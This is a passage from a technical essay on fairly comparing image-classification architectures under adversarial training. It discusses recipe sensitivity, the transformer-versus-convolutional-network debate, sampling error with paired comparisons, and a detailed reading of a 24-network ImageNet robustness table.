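ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 29 million weights, is the best example of a ranking that reverses. Under the fast training of Peng and colleagues, it had 21.35% clean accuracy and 10.51% under attack at ε = 4, the latter about twenty points below ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues list results for both architectures from other groups, each trained with a single attack step for 100 to 110 epochs. There, ConvNeXt-T has 71.60% clean accuracy and 44.40% under AutoAttack at ε = 4, while ResNet-50 has 67.44% and 35.54%, so ConvNeXt-T leads by about nine points under attack.

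ConvNeXt-T had learned very little, but it hadn't collapsed. At ε = 2 it kept 72% of its correct answers, close to ResNet-50's 76%. The single-step attack is also unlikely to be the cause, since ConvNeXt-T did well elsewhere with one attack step. Peng and colleagues suspect the optimizer and the learning rate, because networks of this type usually train with a different optimizer and a much lower learning rate. The objection is therefore correct but too narrow, because a recipe can fail on an architecture without catastrophic overfitting, and a check for collapse won't detect that failure.

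Teymourian and colleagues, who found that several fast methods failed on new datasets without retuning, also tested several kinds of network, including a transformer. They ranked training methods, not architectures, but a method that fails on some architectures can't be used to compare them fairly.

There are still good reasons to use fast training when the alternative is 150 multi-step runs, but some precautions help. A stronger attack on a few hundred images, or the gradient cosine that Teymourian and colleagues propose, shows whether a network has collapsed, and training each architecture with several seeds shows whether the collapse was bad luck. Clean accuracy far below what others have reported for the same architecture suggests a bad recipe. The most important precaution is to retrain some of the networks with multi-step training as a control. Peng and colleagues retrained their baseline,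 their winner and an intermediate design. A control like that can expose a false winner, but it can't recover a good design that was rejected because of its fast-training results. The control should therefore include a few rejected designs, beginning with those that had good clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch use information from any other patch, starting in the first layer. In the early 2020s, the main dispute over architectures was whether this makes transformers more robust.

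In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested 49 well-known architectures and over 1,200 automatically generated ones on ImageNet, at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8. They used the same training settings for all the well-known ones. The top four on clean images were all convolutional, and the top five under AutoAttack were all transformers. They concluded that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks of similar size.

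The ranking seems to be of ordinarily trained networks, since Tang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a separate technique. Shafahi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no accuracy left at ε = 2. A ranking of such networks mostly shows which ones fail at slightly larger perturbations than others, and it may not hold once they have all had adversarial training.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares transformers and ResNets under adversarial training. According to Singh and colleagues, it argues that the two are about equally robust if size and training are similar. Singh and colleagues measured the paper's small transformer at 36.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4 and its ResNet-50 at 35.54%. Peng and colleagues list what appears to be the same pair at 35.50% and 35.51%, and neither set of results shows a clear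 winner.

Bai and colleagues got this result by giving the ResNet GELU, a smooth activation function that transformers normally use. In the fast-training tests of Peng and colleagues, that change alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.43% to 33.12%. Whether transformers beat ResNet-50 therefore depends partly on whether a ResNet-50 with a different activation function still counts as a ResNet-50.

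Singh and colleagues trained both kinds of network themselves and improved the recipe in stages. The table compares ConvNeXt-T with ViT-S, a small transformer. Both start with a few ordinary convolutional layers, and they are similar in size and compute. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million weights and uses 4.6 billion operations per image, while ViT-S has 22.8 million weights and uses 5.0 billion. Attacked accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at ε = 4.

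| Recipe, each row adding to the last | ConvNeXt-T clean | ViT-S clean | ConvNeXt-T attacked | ViT-S attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 62.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 69.1% | 71.2% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy image augmentation | 69.1% | 69.9% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 72.7% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Each row is a fair comparison in that both networks had the same recipe, data and attack. The convolutional network leads by 3.2 points in the first row, trails by 2.1 in the second, and leads by 3.5 and 1.4 in the last two. A research group that had stopped at the second row could have concluded in good faith that the transformer was better. Singh and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the transformer needing longer training before it can benefit from heavy augmentation.

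The recipe also affects accuracy far more than the choice between the two architectures. From the first row to the last, ConvNeXt-T gains 11.9 points and ViT-S gains 13.7. Even the few convolutional layers at the start of ViT-S improve its accuracy by more than the final gap between the architectures, since it ends at 44.0% without them.

Results for larger networks are similar. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B had 75.90% clean accuracy and 56.14% under attack, and ViT-B had 76.30% and 54.66%. But when Singh and colleagues limited the attack by the L2 norm, which neither network had been trained against, ViT-B had 56.30% accuracy and ConvNeXt-B had 49.12%. They conclude that neither architecture is clearly better.

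Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) disagree in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, compares 55 ImageNet models by their full accuracy curves rather than their accuracy at a single ε. They report that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. Swin, a transformer that processes the image in stages, did best, with over 60% accuracy at ε = 4. They credit its combination of stages and attention, which they think helps training focus on global features.

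Liu and colleagues also criticise Robust ART for using identical training settings, because these left every architecture well short of its best. Tang and colleagues had earlier found transformers more robust, while Mahmood and colleagues had found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the different perturbation sizes in the two studies. That is plausible, since accuracy curves can cross, but the studies may also have differed in other ways.

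The apparent advantage of transformers probably depends on which convolutional networks they are compared with. Singh and colleagues list a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B, each with about 88 million weights, that another group trained in the same way, with 300 epochs and three attack steps. Swin-B reached 56.16% under AutoAttack and ConvNeXt-B reached 55.82%, a difference of 17 images out of 5,000. A transformer may well beat a ResNet from 2015 easily, but there is little evidence that it has an advantage over a convolutional network from 2022 at the training norm.

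A single entry in the same list is weak evidence about an architecture. ViT-B appears with 43.02%, 50.02% and 53.50%, depending on who trained it and for how long. Accuracy also depends on test resolution. Singh and colleagues trained on images 224 pixels wide and gained between 0.2 and 2.2 points under attack by testing each network at its best resolution.

### Sampling error and seeds

Suppose the comparison is fair in every respect and A leads by one point. The test images are a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different accuracies. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

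√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 50% and n = 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error is 0.5 points. The measured accuracy is then within about one point of the true accuracy on new images of the same kind 95% of the time. The standard error is 0.7 points for the 5,000 ImageNet images in Singh and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, and 0.2 points for the full 50,000.

When two networks are tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, and each accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points. A one-point lead would be only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

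Both networks normally face the same images, however, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right under attack, and c the number that only B gets right. Then

difference = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

Say A gets 5,000 of 10,000 images right and B gets 4,900. If 4,100 of these are the same images, then A alone is right on b = 900 and B alone is right on c = 800. The difference is still one point, but its standard error is √1,700 / 10,000, or 0.41 points, so the lead is now 2.4 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the networks agree more, and robust networks tend to agree a lot, as Pan found when comparing training methods. The calculation needs both networks' results for each image, not just their overall accuracies.

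Pairing only settles which of these two trained networks is better. The claim was about architectures, and training A again with another seed gives another network. In the five repeated runs of free training by Shafahi and colleagues, attacked accuracy had a spread of 0.19 points. These five networks faced the same test images, so the spread comes from training and has to be added to the sampling error. If both architectures vary by 0.19 points and each has one run, the standard error of the difference becomes

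√( 0.41² + 0.19² + 0.19² ) ≈ 0.49 points

The one-point lead is down to two standard errors, which is borderline.

Fast training varied far more, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs. If two architectures each varied that much, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of about 4.4 points from seeds alone, and a larger test set wouldn't reduce it. Averages mean little with a spread that large, and it is better to count the failed runs.

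Trying many designs introduces another error, because the best result is partly due to luck. Among 36 equally good designs, the best would typically score about two standard deviations above average. Peng and colleagues tried 36 ways of distributing the layers and chose one with 33.33% accuracy at ε = 4. Another arrangement, with three stages instead of four, had 33.24%. The chosen design's lead of 2.9 points over ResNet-50 is too large to be sampling error, but these figures don't show that it is the best of the 36.

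### Reading one table in full

Peng and colleagues trained 24 networks on ImageNet with the same fast procedure at ε = 5, then attacked each one with PGD-10 at three perturbation sizes. The second column gives the number of weights in millions.

| Network | Weights | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| MobileNet V2 | 4 | 41.60% | 31.23% | 21.89% | 8.94% |
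| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 48.78% | 37.74% | 26.90% | 10.92% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 7 | 49.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 52.29% | 40.06% | 28.72% | 12.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 46.59% | 35.05% | 24.64% | 9.95% |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 15 | 57.26% | 45.74% | 33.85% | 15.37% |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 19 | 59.15% | 47.09% | 34.82% | 15.51% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21 | 57.64% | 45.89% | 33.48% | 14.03% |
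| ResNeXt-50 | 25 | 57.33% | 45.46% | 33.08% | 14.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 62.27% | 51.67% | 39.88% | 18.99% |
| Swin-T | 28 | 38.83% | 28.08% | 18.49% | 6.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 21.35% | 15.39% | 10.51% | 4.07% |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 | 59.80% | 47.60% | 35.35% | 15.77% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 30 | 55.90% | 44.80% | 33.26% | 14.53% |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39 | 63.61% | 52.26% | 40.15% | 19.21% |
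| RegNetX-8GF | 40 | 60.26% | 48.98% | 36.89% | 17.22% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 58.04% | 45.72% | 33.90% | 15.93% |
| RobArch-M | 46 | 64.40% | 53.97% | 42.06% | 20.98% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 61.55% | 48.50% | 35.85% | 15.87% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 69 | 60.66% | 46.99% | 34.10% | 15.37% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 66.08% | 55.52% | 43.81% | 22.50% |
| WideResNet101-2 | 127 | 61.63% | 49.10% | 36.23% | 16.14% |

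Clean accuracy is the first figure to check because it shows which networks learned anything. SqueezeNet's 0.10% is equivalent to random guessing among a thousand classes, so its training failed completely. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T score far below the other networks of their size, and there is good evidence that the training recipe caused ConvNeXt-T's low score. ShuffleNet appears to have trained properly, and its accuracy is more than three points higher than ResNet-18's.

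At ε = 2, ShuffleNet's accuracy collapses to 0.01%, or about five images out of 50,000, which is visible only in the attacked columns. The four best networks on clean images, RobArch-L, RobArch-M, RegNetY-8GF and RobArch-S, are also the four best at ε = 2, in the same order. But clean accuracy doesn't fully predict accuracy under attack. EfficientNet-B5 has almost the same clean accuracy as ResNet-50 but is 2.1 points ahead at ε = 2.

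At ε = 4, the size nearest the training limit, the top four architectures rank in the same order as on clean images, but some of those below them change places. RegNetX-8GF rises from eighth to fifth, ahead of WideResNet101-2, which has three times as many weights. RegNetY-8GF leads RobArch-S by 0.27 points, less than the unpaired sampling error of about 0.3. Its 1.3-point lead on clean images is well above that error.

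At ε = 8, which is larger than the ε used in training, every architecture's accuracy is below 23% and the gaps between them are smaller. ResNet-101 moves ahead of ResNet-152 by 0.06 percentage points, but this is a difference of about 30 images and is too small to matter. The top four architectures keep the same order.

RobArch-S's lead over ResNet-50 is the best supported. The two have the same number of weights, and RobArch-S is ahead by 6.2 points on clean images and by 9.0, 9.5 and 6.4 points at the three perturbation sizes. It also leads after standard training when tested with AutoAttack, though it needs about 50% more computation per image. Peng and colleagues also list AutoAttack results at ε = 4 after standard training for ResNet-18, WideResNet50-2 and the two larger RobArch networks. The six networks, all relatives of ResNet, rank in the same order as under fast training, with accuracy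 ranging from 25.32% for ResNet-18 to 48.94% for RobArch-L.

The table supports ranking the RegNets, DenseNets and EfficientNets under this recipe where the gaps are several points wide, though it gives no spread across seeds. It doesn't support ranking SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet, Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T, because this fast training procedure didn't work on them. Their rows are therefore not useful for choosing an architecture for multi-step training.
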